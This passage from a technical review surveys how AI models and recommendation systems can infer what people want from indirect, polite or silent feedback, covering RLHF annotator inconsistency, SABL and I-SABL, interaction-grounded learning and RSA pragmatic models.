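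Later behaviour may qualify, especially when she has something to lose. Suppose an indirect speaker wants half the proposals, and 3 in 22 of the meetings she accepts are ones she didn't want. Even if she eventually cancels all of those and no others, the assistant has to follow 21 accepted meetings to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a cancellation. That takes about 38 proposals, twice as many as with anchors, but the assistant never has to propose something it knows she doesn't want. However, people also attend meetings they would rather avoid, and someone who can't refuse her manager probably can't cancel on him either.

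Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) made a similar choice for preference data in *PrefPalette*. They argue that annotators may choose the respectable answer over the one they would enjoy, for example recommending "Planet Earth" over "Love Island" for a relaxing evening. So they trained their model on votes from the discussion site Reddit, and it predicted these votes in 45 communities much better than the language model GPT-4o did. But conventions affect votes too. The trained model gave weight to long comments in a history forum and to sarcasm in one about malicious compliance. Users may vote for a comment because it suits the forum as well as because they like it, so predicting votes more accurately doesn't show that votes are closer to what people want.

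Asking in private is meant to change the speaker's convention without changing her preference. If an indirect speaker answers like the direct one when nobody else can see her reply, her yes-rate drops by 15 percentage points, whatever she wants. With only "yes" or "not yes" on record, the assistant would need about 170 proposals in each setting for an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop by the usual statistical standard, so it should keep the wording of her replies here too. In the experiment by Nass, Moon and Carney, people rated a computer less kindly when a different machine asked, so even a change of listener can change the answer. But a speaker who hints out of habit will also hint in private, so an assistant that saw no drop would be wrong to conclude that she was direct.

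### Annotators' habits in preference data

The same confusion affects the ratings that developers use to train language models. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people scored answers or prompts on long numerical scales. When one person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety controls harm ratings of 100 and 0.

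The researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator gave different ratings to identical exchanges. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. In these 39 cases, there may be no settled preference for a better model of the speaker to recover.

Differences in convention are harder to find because an annotator who always follows the same habit looks consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three people who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Each could give the same ratings a month later and still disagree with the others. If they want different things, a developer might personalise the model, but if they only understand the word differently, the developer should rewrite the question. The researchers suggest interviewing annotators or using statistical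 tests for items that work differently in different groups. Adding a vignette to the instructions might also help. If it describes a reader who has two minutes and needs the correct dose of a medicine, an annotator who still prefers the comforting answer is probably using a different meaning of "helpful".

Removing inconsistent annotators could introduce a new bias. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, on a 100-point scale, and filtering out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistent annotators tend to rate more permissively. But someone who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select people who favour the top of the scale. The researchers say nobody yet knows whether such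 filtering produces better reward models.

An annotator's habits may also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful conditions could change which answers people prefer. They let the reward depend on the rater's state s, so the probability of choosing answer y over y′ for a prompt x becomes:

P(y over y′ | x, s) = σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y′ | s))

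Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which gives the usual comparison formula when the state makes no difference. Training fits a single reward to the average of these probabilities over all the states in the data. If the effects of different states cancel out, more ratings will reduce the error. But if most annotators are tired and tiredness pushes them all towards soothing answers, more ratings won't remove the error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and report no results. Repeating a few anchor items through an annotator's shift would be an easy first check, since the right answers stay the same while the annotator gets tired.

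## Learning what a person's praise, criticism and silence mean

An assistant without anchor items can sometimes make its own from a person's clear feedback. It can learn part of what she wants from that feedback, then use this to work out what her less clear feedback means. The simplest case is interpreting silence from a person who otherwise only rewards or punishes. Working out what a hint means from its wording requires other methods.

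### How trainers use silence

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats. Every two seconds a rat came from one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers then sorted the training sessions by what the trainer did more than half the time:

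| Strategy | After a correct move | After an incorrect move | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

These 227 sessions came from 105 people, many of them recruited through dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is a common method. The mix was very different among people recruited through Mechanical Turk, where 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and only 59 were reward-focused in the three studies that varied the trainee's appearance. Training a dog rather than a robot, or a snake rather than an arrow, made no reliable difference. A builder therefore can't assume the volunteers' proportions apply to other users.

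### What silence means

Loftin and colleagues assume that the trainer first judges whether the move was right, and misjudges it with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise gives a reward. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes. This gives the following probabilities:

| Feedback | If the move was right | If the move was wrong |
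|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

Suppose a reward-focused trainer misjudges 5 percent of moves, whether they are right or wrong. She stays silent after 10 percent of the moves she thinks are right and 90 percent of the moves she thinks are wrong. She is therefore silent after 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14 percent of moves that are actually right and 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 86 percent of those that are actually wrong. If a move was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it was wrong rises to 0.86 when she is silent. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two silence rates swapped, a move followed by silence is right with probability 0.86. If the two rates are equal, silence doesn't change the probability that the move was right.

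Rewards and punishments mean the same thing whatever the strategy. A reward multiplies the odds that the move was right by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 here, and a punishment divides them by 19. Because their meaning is fixed, a learner can use them to discover the strategy.

### Learning the task and the strategy together

Loftin and colleagues introduced this model in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) and built two learners on it. Strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL) needs the trainer's silence rates in advance. For each place a rat can come from, SABL stores the probability that each move is right. It makes the move most likely to be right, then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule using the table above.

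Inferring SABL (I-SABL) doesn't know the silence rates. It uses expectation maximisation, a method that alternates between estimating the hidden quantities and improving the answer. I-SABL starts with a random guess at the right move for every situation. It works out how well each possible pair of silence rates would explain the whole history of feedback if that guess were correct. For each situation, it then picks the move with the highest score:

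score = A × (rewards − punishments) + B × silences

The counts cover the feedback that followed this move in this situation. A is the logarithm of (1 − ε)/ε. B is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of silence after a right move and its probability after a wrong one. The average is taken over the possible silence rates, each weighted by how well it explains the history. I-SABL repeats the two steps until its guess stops changing. For the reward-focused trainer above, A is 2.94 and B would approach −1.82, so a silence would count against a move about 60 percent as heavily as a punishment.

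The situations where I-SABL has already learned the right move from rewards and punishments therefore serve as anchor items. If the trainer says nothing when the dog gets these wrong, I-SABL can infer that her silence probably means "wrong" in other situations too.

In the first volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two learners that counted a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and chose the move with the highest average. One ignored silence and the other counted it as 0. SABL learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions, against 17 and 19 percent for the others. This version of SABL assumed a balanced trainer, so it ignored silence too. Its lead must therefore have come from treating explicit feedback as evidence about the right move instead of averaging it.

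The second study does test how silence is interpreted. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for SABL, which still assumed a balanced trainer. Only 26 people completed a session. Most trainers in this study were reward-focused, which made their silence especially informative, so the gain would probably be smaller among people like the Mechanical Turk participants.

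Loftin and colleagues also simulated trainers on a larger task with 192 possible target behaviours. The table gives the average number of steps each learner took to identify the right one.

| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, assumes balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, assumes reward-focused | 67 | 65 | Usually failed |
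| SABL, assumes punishment-focused | 66 | Usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence made learning slower, but interpreting it backwards usually prevented learning. A builder who must assume one strategy for everyone should therefore choose the balanced one, which treats silence as uninformative. Inferring the trainer's strategy made learning only slightly worse even when the trainer was balanced. However, the simulated trainers followed the model exactly, and I-SABL had only three strategies to choose from.

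In the first volunteer study, trainers ended about 15 percent of sessions with a different strategy from the one they began with, most often because they had focused on rewards and then started to punish mistakes. One trainer described allowing mistakes while the dog was new and punishing them once it had learned the task. With this trainer, silence after a move at first meant little or counted against the move, and later suggested that the move was fine. I-SABL assumes that a trainer's strategy stays the same, so it would average the two periods.

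### Telling people what silence will mean

A designer can also try to settle the convention in advance. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) proposed policy shaping, which treats feedback as a direct label on whether an action was right and, as Loftin and colleagues point out, learns nothing about the trainer's target behaviour from silence. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested the method with 26 people teaching a program to play Pac-Man. They varied the verbal instructions to teachers and the interpretation of silence, and found that both changed how useful the feedback was.

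An assistant could similarly tell a new user, "If you don't reply, I'll assume the draft is fine." In Lewis's terms, the assistant would be choosing one equilibrium for both of them. Saying this takes almost no effort, but it works only if she remembers and follows the rule. The assistant could check this with I-SABL's approach, by looking at how often she stays silent about drafts she has already shown she dislikes.

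Agents trained by the human teachers also played better than agents trained by a program that based its feedback on one known winning strategy. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may not discourage other ways of winning. If so, the model should treat every acceptable action as correct, whereas I-SABL looks for a single correct action in each situation.

### Learning when no signal has a known meaning

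I-SABL is given the meanings of rewards and punishments in advance. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2019), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, gave a robot less of this knowledge, so it had to learn what a teacher's instruction signals meant while it learned the task. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, went further and gave the learner no explicit reward and no signals with known meanings. One of their examples is a smart speaker that has to learn how its user shows pleasure or annoyance.

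In each round, the learner sees a situation, chooses an action and observes some feedback. The action has either succeeded (a reward of 1) or failed (0), but the learner never sees which. It has to learn a policy π for choosing actions and a decoder ψ that gives each piece of feedback a score from 0 to 1. Xie and colleagues have it maximise the difference between the average score under its policy and the average score under random actions. This difference equals:

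(V(π) − V(random)) × Δψ

V is the share of actions that succeed, and Δψ is the decoder's average score after successes minus its average score after failures. The equation holds only if feedback depends only on whether the action succeeded, so that a satisfied user reacts the same way regardless of the action or the situation.

A learner could also get a positive product from two negative factors, by reversing the decoder and then deliberately failing. The same mirror-image problem prevents anyone from inferring preferences from behaviour alone. Xie and colleagues rule it out by assuming that random actions mostly fail. If one of ten possible actions is right, always succeeding with the correct decoder gives (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, and always failing with the reversed decoder gives (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. With two actions, both products are 0.5 and the learner can't tell which decoder is right.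 An assistant would therefore have this problem when choosing only between moving a meeting and keeping it, but not when finding the right slot among ten.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on a program that had to name handwritten digits. After each answer, the program received a picture of a handwritten 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong, but it wasn't told what the pictures meant. It reached 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 85.6 percent for a program that received the reward directly.

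Xie and colleagues show that a program can sort feedback into groups and still be unable to tell which group means approval. Suppose approval is a picture of one particular digit, and disapproval is a picture of any of the other nine. If the program guesses at random, it will see all ten digits equally often, whichever one means approval. It can learn which digit means approval only from the connection between its actions and the feedback.

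### When people use the same word in opposite ways

The original method assumes that everyone shows approval in the same way. Xie and colleagues extended it in 2022 to let feedback depend on the action, but still not on the person. In *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) instead let each user of a recommendation system express satisfaction in her own way, but assumed that she does so in the same way for all content. This means that the feedback y is independent of the action a, given the person x and her reaction r.

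Under this assumption, a user's feedback gives evidence about what the system recommended only by revealing how the user felt about it. Suppose an assistant proposes one of ten meeting slots at random. Only one suits the user, who says "lovely" to that slot and "fine" to the others. After "lovely", the probability that the assistant proposed the suitable slot rises from 0.1 to 1. After "fine", the probability for each of the other nine rises only to 0.11. A second user says "fine" when she is pleased and "lovely" when she isn't, so her "fine" identifies the suitable slot. The assistant can therefore learn which word each user says when pleased without being told.

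Maghakian and colleagues turn this into a test. They train a model to predict the action from the person and the feedback, and compare the prediction with the probability of choosing that action in the first place. They assume that people are indifferent to more than half of what a random policy would show them, and that each person's feedback reveals her reaction exactly. If she was indifferent (r = 0), then:

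P(a | y, x) = P(a | x) × P(r = 0 | a, x) / P(r = 0 | x) ≤ 2 × P(a | x)

The inequality holds because the numerator's second factor is at most 1 and the denominator is more than 1/2. If the feedback more than doubles the probability of the action, the person can't have been indifferent.

She may still have hated it, since strong dislike identifies an item as well as strong liking does. So the system also needs at least one "definitely negative" signal, such as a dislike button, which satisfied users never press and dissatisfied users press at least sometimes. When the feedback passes the factor-of-two test, the system records a reward of −1/d if the negative signal is present and +1 if it isn't, where d is the designer's estimate of how often dissatisfied users give that signal.

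When d is 0.2, a disliked item scores −5 a fifth of the time and +1 otherwise, which averages −0.2. This is below 0, the score for indifference, so the system learns to avoid the item. But if one user presses the button only 10 percent of the time when she dislikes an item, the average is +0.4, and the system learns to show her more of what she dislikes.

### Tests of the personalised method

For their first simulation, Maghakian and colleagues created 100 users and 100 words. Half the words were good and half were bad. Half the users chose good words for successes and bad words for failures, and the other half did the reverse. The system knew which user was speaking but not which convention that user followed. It still separated both the users and the words cleanly into two groups. This shows that the method can handle opposite conventions, though real users rarely follow a convention so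 strictly.

The second simulation used Facebook posts from five news outlets in 2016. The researchers compared their personalised method with policies designed to attract emoji reactions or comments, both modelled on formulas Facebook had used. Readers of CBS News and CNN showed much of their dissatisfaction through emoji, so the emoji policy showed them posts they disliked. The comment policy worked for CBS readers but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC News, Fox News and *The New York Times*. The personalised method, which treated "angry" as definitely negative, did well with all five groups.

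The researchers in this simulation derived readers' satisfaction from statistics on reactions to the posts, not from readers' own reports. They then generated each reader group's feedback from that satisfaction alone, which made the independence assumption true by construction.

Maghakian and colleagues also used data from an image recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. Compared with the service's hand-built formula, the personalised method changed clicks by a factor of 1.07, likes by 1.03 and dislikes by 1.07, but all three 95 percent intervals include 1, which is consistent with no change. They call the two equivalent in their results but say in their discussion that the new method did better. Without a definitely negative signal, dislikes rose by 34 percent (interval 14 to 56 percent). In a separate comparison, dislikes were 0.92 for the personalised method and 1.31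 for a policy trained on clicks.

Matching a hand-built formula without having to write one is useful. But the researchers had to judge success by clicks, likes and dislikes, the same signals whose meaning is in question. If some users click on things they dislike, getting more clicks from them isn't an improvement.

### Guarantees and what they assume

When the system has to estimate the probabilities in the factor-of-two test, a tiny error can change the recorded reward from 0 to 1 if the true ratio is close to the threshold. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, replaced the sudden jump with a ramp, so that small estimation errors cause only small errors in the reward. With exact probabilities, the ramp gives a reward that is never higher than the true one and equals it for the best action.

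This let them prove the first guarantee for personalised feedback. Over T rounds, the total reward the system loses compared with the best policy grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the bound on the average loss per round falls tenfold when the number of rounds grows a thousandfold. In a digit task where the meaning of the feedback picture changed with the digit, the better of their two algorithms reached 90.3 percent accuracy with the ramp and 89.4 percent with the jump. Accuracy varied by about four points over four runs, so the experiment doesn't show that the ramp helps much in practice.

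The proof still assumes that a person's feedback doesn't depend on the action once we know her reaction, and that her feedback reveals the reaction exactly. It covers only success and failure, and success has to be rare. The success probabilities of the K actions must add up to at most M, where M is below K/2, and the best action must succeed with a probability above M/(K − M). If only one of ten slots suits the user, M is 1, so that slot has to succeed more than one time in nine.

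The researchers also tried written feedback, with a language model playing the user. They told the model whether to be satisfied or unsatisfied with an answer, and the system learned from the model's replies to pick better answers. This is a useful check that the method can handle text, but it doesn't test whether the method can detect dissatisfaction that a real user is trying to hide.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to tasks with several steps and feedback only at the end, such as a conversation that leads to a booking. The bound on total loss grows as about T^(3/4), where T is the number of conversations, so cutting the bound on average loss tenfold takes ten thousand times as many conversations. In a simulation where the signal was reversed in 30 percent of episodes,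 depending on a context the system could see, the average reward approached 0.7, close to the best possible 0.729.

A conversation may also reach a point where every available action would do equally well or badly. Feedback there doesn't vary with the action, so the system can't use it to learn how good that point is. The designer has to supply a value, such as 0 for a conversation that has broken down. If a user answers "lovely" to everything, every ending looks like such a point, so the system would give them all the designer's default value and learn nothing about what she wants.

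### Which assumptions fail for polite speakers

SABL accounts for mistaken feedback but not for praise given out of kindness. Praise from the kind reviewer with a social weight of 3 should multiply the odds that a draft is good by only 1.8 (0.99/0.55). With an error rate of 0.05, SABL multiplies them by 19. Starting from even odds, three compliments would bring SABL's estimate to 6,859 to 1, when the right figure is about 6 to 1. Raising the error rate wouldn't solve the problem, because SABL would then also give less weight to her criticism, which is very reliable.

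Polite speakers also violate the assumption that feedback reveals the reaction exactly, but the effect depends on how often they hide their reactions. Suppose an assistant proposes one of ten slots at random to the indirect speaker in the reply table, who wants only one of them. Since she accepts 95 percent of wanted proposals and 15 percent of unwanted ones, a "yes" raises the probability that the assistant proposed the wanted slot from 0.10 to 0.41, which passes the factor-of-two test. The probability that it proposed any particular unwanted slot falls to 0.07, so the system doesn't record a reward when she accepts an unwanted slot out of politeness. If she answered like the kind reviewer instead, praise would raise the probability for the wanted slot only to 0.17. None of her replies would pass the test, so the system would learn nothing from her.

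The definitely negative signal is also difficult to use, because a person who avoids saying "no" may avoid the dislike button too. A designer who sets one value of d for everyone will misread these users most. For them, a later cancellation may again be the better signal.

Speakers who hide displeasure only on some topics are even harder to interpret. A user might readily correct an assistant's formatting but never comment on its tone, because criticising tone feels personal. She might stay silent after 90 percent of the formatting choices she thinks are right and 10 percent of those she thinks are wrong. I-SABL can learn her strategy only from formatting, since she gives no explicit feedback on tone. It would then apply that strategy to tone and treat each silence as approval with probability 0.86. If it started from even odds, three silences about a tone she dislikes would move its estimate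 to 232 to 1 that she likes it. Loftin and colleagues list feedback whose meaning varies between parts of a task as a problem for later work.

In interaction-grounded learning, if the user chooses the topic and the assistant chooses how to answer, the topic can be part of the context x. The system can then learn what her feedback means on each topic, given enough data from her on each one. If the assistant chooses the topic, the independence assumption fails. Suppose it recommends one of ten things to read, including her manager's newsletter. She says "great" to the one article she likes, "fine" to eight others, and "how nice" to the newsletter, whatever she thinks of it. "Great" and "how nice" each identify a single item, so "how nice" also passes the factor-of-two test. Since it isn't definitely negative, the system counts it as delight and keeps recommending the newsletter.

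Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can depend on content in practice. They consider the problem intractable if feedback can depend on the person and the content in any way, but think a restricted form of dependence might be manageable. One possible restriction is to assume that each person has only a few sensitive topics, and to ignore her praise and silence on those. To find out which topics are sensitive for her, the system would still need evidence other than what she tells it, such as whether she ever opens the newsletter.

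## Learning how a speaker uses words and hints

The phrase "it might be difficult" has a literal meaning, and a speaker who uses it has chosen it over other phrases. A listener with an RSA-style speaker model can use both facts to learn her convention while working out what she wants. Interaction-grounded learning would instead treat the phrase as an arbitrary signal, like a picture of a digit.

### Updating two beliefs together

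The listener gives a probability to every pair of preference and convention, and updates all the pairs after each reply:

P(preference, convention | reply, context) ∝ P(preference | context) × P(convention) × P(reply | preference, context, convention)

The listener uses Bayes' rule as before, but now infers the convention instead of assuming it. To get the probability of a convention, the listener adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it, and does the same for a preference.

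With the reply table there are four pairs. Suppose they start out equally likely, and the person says "it might be difficult":

| Speaker and preference | Before | P("difficult") | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, willing | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Direct, unwilling | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Indirect, willing | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.04 |
| Indirect, unwilling | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

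One mention of a difficulty has raised the probability that she is indirect from 0.50 to 0.68, the sum of the two indirect rows. The probability that she is unwilling, the sum of the two unwilling rows, is 0.80, the same as when the assistant averaged the two speakers.

The assistant carries the 0.68 probability that she is indirect over to its next proposal, about a different meeting. If she mentions a difficulty again, that probability rises to 0.82, and the probability that her first reply was a refusal rises from 0.80 to 0.86. If she instead turns down the second proposal with a plain "no", the probability that she is indirect drops to 0.12, and the probability that her first reply was a refusal drops to 0.55. Her "no" to the second proposal is therefore a reason to reconsider moving the first meeting. The assistant can make this correction only if it has kept her earlier replies, not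 just its conclusions about them.

Updating the belief about the convention first, and then using the new belief to interpret the same reply, counts the reply twice. Starting from 0.68 and applying Bayes' rule to "it might be difficult" again gives a refusal a probability of 0.86, which the assistant should reach only after she has used the phrase about two proposals.

The reply table lists three replies and two conventions. RSA models can handle remarks that aren't in a table, but their designers have to decide which part of the speaker's convention the listener should infer.

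### Uncertainty about what the words mean

The uncertain part can be the speaker's lexicon, which specifies the states in which each of her utterances is true:

L1(s, lexicon | u) ∝ P(s) × P(lexicon) × S1(u | s, lexicon)

Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016) call this lexical uncertainty in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*. They wanted to explain why people take a long phrase to mean something unusual when a shorter one would have been just as true. The basic RSA model can't explain this, for reasons related to Lewis's coordination problems. A convention that reserved the long phrase for the usual case would also work, and nothing in the basic model favors one convention over the other.

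Suppose a user has reservations about one draft in five, and can call a draft "fine" or say "it does what it needs to do". Both are literally true whether or not she has reservations. If the listener treats these meanings as fixed, hearing the longer phrase leaves his estimate that she has reservations at 0.20. Suppose instead he thinks she may use the longer phrase in a narrower sense, with "I have reservations" and "I have none" equally likely, and that its length halves the weight she gives it.

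If the longer phrase means that she has reservations, she will use it for 71 percent of the drafts she has reservations about, because "fine" would suggest that she probably had none. If it means that she has no reservations, she will use it for only 38 percent of the drafts she is happy with, because "fine" would convey that nearly as well. Hearing the longer phrase therefore raises the probability that she has reservations to 0.32, even though the listener initially had no idea which way she had narrowed its meaning.

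The same approach can distinguish answers that are logically equivalent. *Reasoning about literal meanings* considers the answers "Anne" and "Anne or both" to a question about who came to a party. On the standard account, both answers are true whenever Anne came, with or without Bob. Yet the longer answer suggests the speaker thinks Bob may have come too.

Bergen and colleagues use lexical uncertainty, meaning a listener's uncertainty about what a speaker's words mean, to explain how people understand a remark. Listeners could also use their updated beliefs about those meanings to interpret the speaker's next remark. This may not help with new phrases, since each can have its own meaning.

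### Uncertainty about the speaker's goals

What a listener learns about a speaker's goals applies to new phrases. Suppose an assistant thinks a reviewer is equally likely to have a social weight of 0 or 3, and she calls a draft "good". A reviewer with weight 3 would say this of a bad draft with probability 0.55, and a reviewer with weight 0 with probability 0.10. If the assistant knows the draft was bad, the probability that her weight is 3 therefore rises to 0.85. If it knows the draft was good, the probability rises only to 0.52, because blunt and kind reviewers both praise good work. If it thinks the draft was equally likely to be good or bad, the probability rises to 0.61. Praise for work that the assistant knows is bad is therefore a useful anchor item.

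People make similar inferences. In *Talking with tact*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2016) tested an early version of the politeness model in two experiments. In one, 35 people read, for example, that Ann had baked a cake and that Bob wanted to be honest, nice or mean when she asked him about it. They saw his answer, which ranged from "terrible" to "amazing", and estimated how many hearts out of five he would really give the cake. The model explained 91 percent of the variance in their average estimates.

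In the other, 45 people saw the true rating along with the verdict and judged how likely Bob was to have each of the three goals. The model explained 82 percent of the variance in these judgments. But it treats being nice and being mean as exact opposites, and the participants did not. They thought a truthful "amazing" was both honest and nice, but they didn't think a truthful "terrible" was especially mean.

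In each experiment, Yoon and colleagues told participants either the speaker's goal or the true rating and asked them to infer the other. An assistant that reads "good" from a new user has neither piece of information. The experiments also don't supply settings to reuse, because the model's estimated value for each extra heart was 6.4 when people inferred ratings and 1.4 when they inferred goals, and the 95 percent intervals didn't overlap.

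The model, which had no way to represent sarcasm, did worst when Bob wanted to be mean. If he then called the cake "amazing", participants took him to be sarcastic and guessed that the cake was below average.

### Uncertainty about whether she means it literally

In the basic RSA model, a listener never arrives at a meaning that the words literally rule out. If a speaker says "the weather is amazing" during a blizzard, the listener has to conclude that the speaker likes blizzards. Earlier extensions avoided this problem by letting the speaker convey a feeling, such as annoyance, as well as a fact. But the designer then has to work out which feelings might matter in each setting.

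Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)^2*, let the listener consider the speaker's rhetorical strategy instead. Each strategy r has a function f that gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well a meaning fits the words under that strategy:

L0(s | u, r) ∝ P(s) × f(s, u, r)

For "the weather is amazing" in a blizzard, the function for irony gives 1 to terrible weather and 0 to amazing weather. The speaker and the pragmatic listener then reason as usual within each strategy, and the listener averages the results:

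L1(s | u) = Σ P(r | u) × L1(s | u, r)

The sum runs over the strategies, and every term also depends on the context.

The researchers compared the model with people's interpretations in two earlier datasets. One covered remarks about prices, such as "the electric kettle costs 1,001 dollars", which could be literal, exaggerated, understated or rounded. They wrote the strategy functions by hand and gave each strategy a probability of one quarter. The model's probabilities differed from people's by 0.047 on average, slightly more than the 0.044 for the older model based on feelings. The equal probabilities made the model less accurate. When someone says a kettle costs 51 dollars, nobody suspects an understatement, but the model still gave that strategy a quarter of the weight.

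The other dataset covered remarks about the weather, and the new model did slightly better on it, 0.123 to 0.128. However, it was helped by the researchers training its strategy functions on part of the human data and taking the probability of irony from people's ratings. The averaging formula needs that probability as an input and doesn't infer it from the speaker's choice of words, so it doesn't yet do the joint inference used with the reply table. An assistant could do joint inference by starting with a belief about how often this user is ironic and updating it whenever it learns what she meant.

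### How people learn a speaker's habits

Schuster and Degen modelled their gumball participants as listeners of this kind, who update their beliefs about a speaker by Bayes' rule after each clip. But in the first experiment, the cautious speaker said "might" ten times and "probably" five times, so participants could have learned only which word she preferred. In the second, each speaker used both words ten times, and only the proportions of gumballs differed. The 65 participants who passed the attention checks still expected the cautious speaker to say "might" over a wider range of chances (p < 0.01). In a further experiment, exposure to a speaker also changed how people interpreted the words.

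Each participant in those experiments met only one speaker, so they may have been adapting to the situation rather than to the speaker. *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* found that listeners did form expectations about particular speakers. Wu and Cai cite a similar result from 2016 for "some" and "many". *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions* reports that the extent of adaptation varies from person to person, and its title links this variation to working memory.

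Listeners can also learn that a speaker's choice of words means little, as they did with the impaired speaker in Grodner and Sedivy's tall-cup experiment (2011). But Wu and Cai report that the effect disappeared when Grodner and Sedivy did not tell listeners about her impairment and the speaker only added adjectives. Gardner and colleagues (2021) found the effect without such a description, but their speaker also left out adjectives that listeners needed and called objects by the wrong names.

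A study by Pogue and colleagues (2016) may explain the difference. Listeners who heard a speaker say "click on the cake" when there were two cakes expected her to be uninformative in other ways too, but they didn't generalize in this way from a speaker who said too much. Most people sometimes add unnecessary adjectives, so an extra one is weak evidence that a speaker is unusual. An assistant should learn more from a user who leaves out the date of a meeting than from one who states it twice.

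Prior expectations can also prevent learning. Speakers usually say "uh" before a word that is hard to retrieve. Wu and Cai describe a 2019 experiment in which listeners readily learned the reverse pattern from a native speaker but showed no sign of learning it from a non-native one. Results for grammar are less secure, because some studies of how listeners adapt to a speaker's sentence structures have failed to replicate, as Schuster and Degen note.

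Even a well-learned convention may not carry over to another subject. In *To know what you might say, I will probably need to know*, Wang, Anderson and Prasad analysed how 85 people described both gumball machines and election forecasts. Participants preferred "might" for gumballs when the chance was between 30 and 60 percent, much as in the original study, but for elections only at 50 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that people adjust a forecast by how much they trust it before choosing a word. Everyone described the gumballs first, so the order may have contributed to the difference. Still, an assistant that has learned what a user means by "it might rain" should be careful about applying this to "the client might sign".

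### Getting alternatives and probabilities from a language model

An RSA listener needs a list of what else the speaker could have said. Nobody can write that list by hand for free text, but language models can generate it, and they can also estimate how well a phrase fits a meaning. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested both uses on short stories in which someone makes an ironic or sincere remark. In one, a teacher tells the principal that a new pupil who did badly in her entrance exam is "really sharp". A small model, Mistral-7B, estimated the probabilities of four possible meanings, and another, Llama-8B, generated 50 alternative remarks per story.

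The table gives the average probability of the correct meaning over 50 stories. The last column gives the results when the pragmatic listener ignored how likely each meaning was in the story before anyone spoke.

| Use of strategies | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener | Pragmatic listener without that prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Weighs irony against sincerity | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
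| Picks the likelier of the two | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

Most of the pragmatic listener's gain came from the prior. Considering irony improved its interpretations, without any further benefit from considering what else the speaker could have said. The alternatives Llama-8B generated tended to be plain statements of the intended meaning, such as "Her scores were well below average." The modelled teacher then has so many plain ways to say that the pupil isn't clever that they hardly ever say "really sharp" to mean it, which makes the remark poor evidence for the correct reading. The researchers suggest generating alternatives separately for each possible meaning.

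The best listener in the table did well with irony but was worse than the language model alone on sincere remarks, giving the correct meaning a probability of 0.77 compared with 0.95. Mistral-7B had estimated the probability that these remarks were literal at 0.55 on average. An assistant with this fault would mistake a good deal of sincere praise for sarcasm.

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), a study with larger models, also found that RSA had little benefit for interpretation. It used a game in which one player gives a clue to a number from 0 to 100 on a scale such as hot to cold, and another guesses the number. For example, "early winter" was a clue for 70, and people guessed 76 on average. The researchers collected clues and guesses from 708 people, then had language models act as the literal listener and supply an alternative clue for each possible number. Adding the RSA layers didn't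 significantly improve the models' guesses, though it did improve their clues. Without RSA, the strongest models, all from 2025 or earlier, already guessed about as accurately as people.

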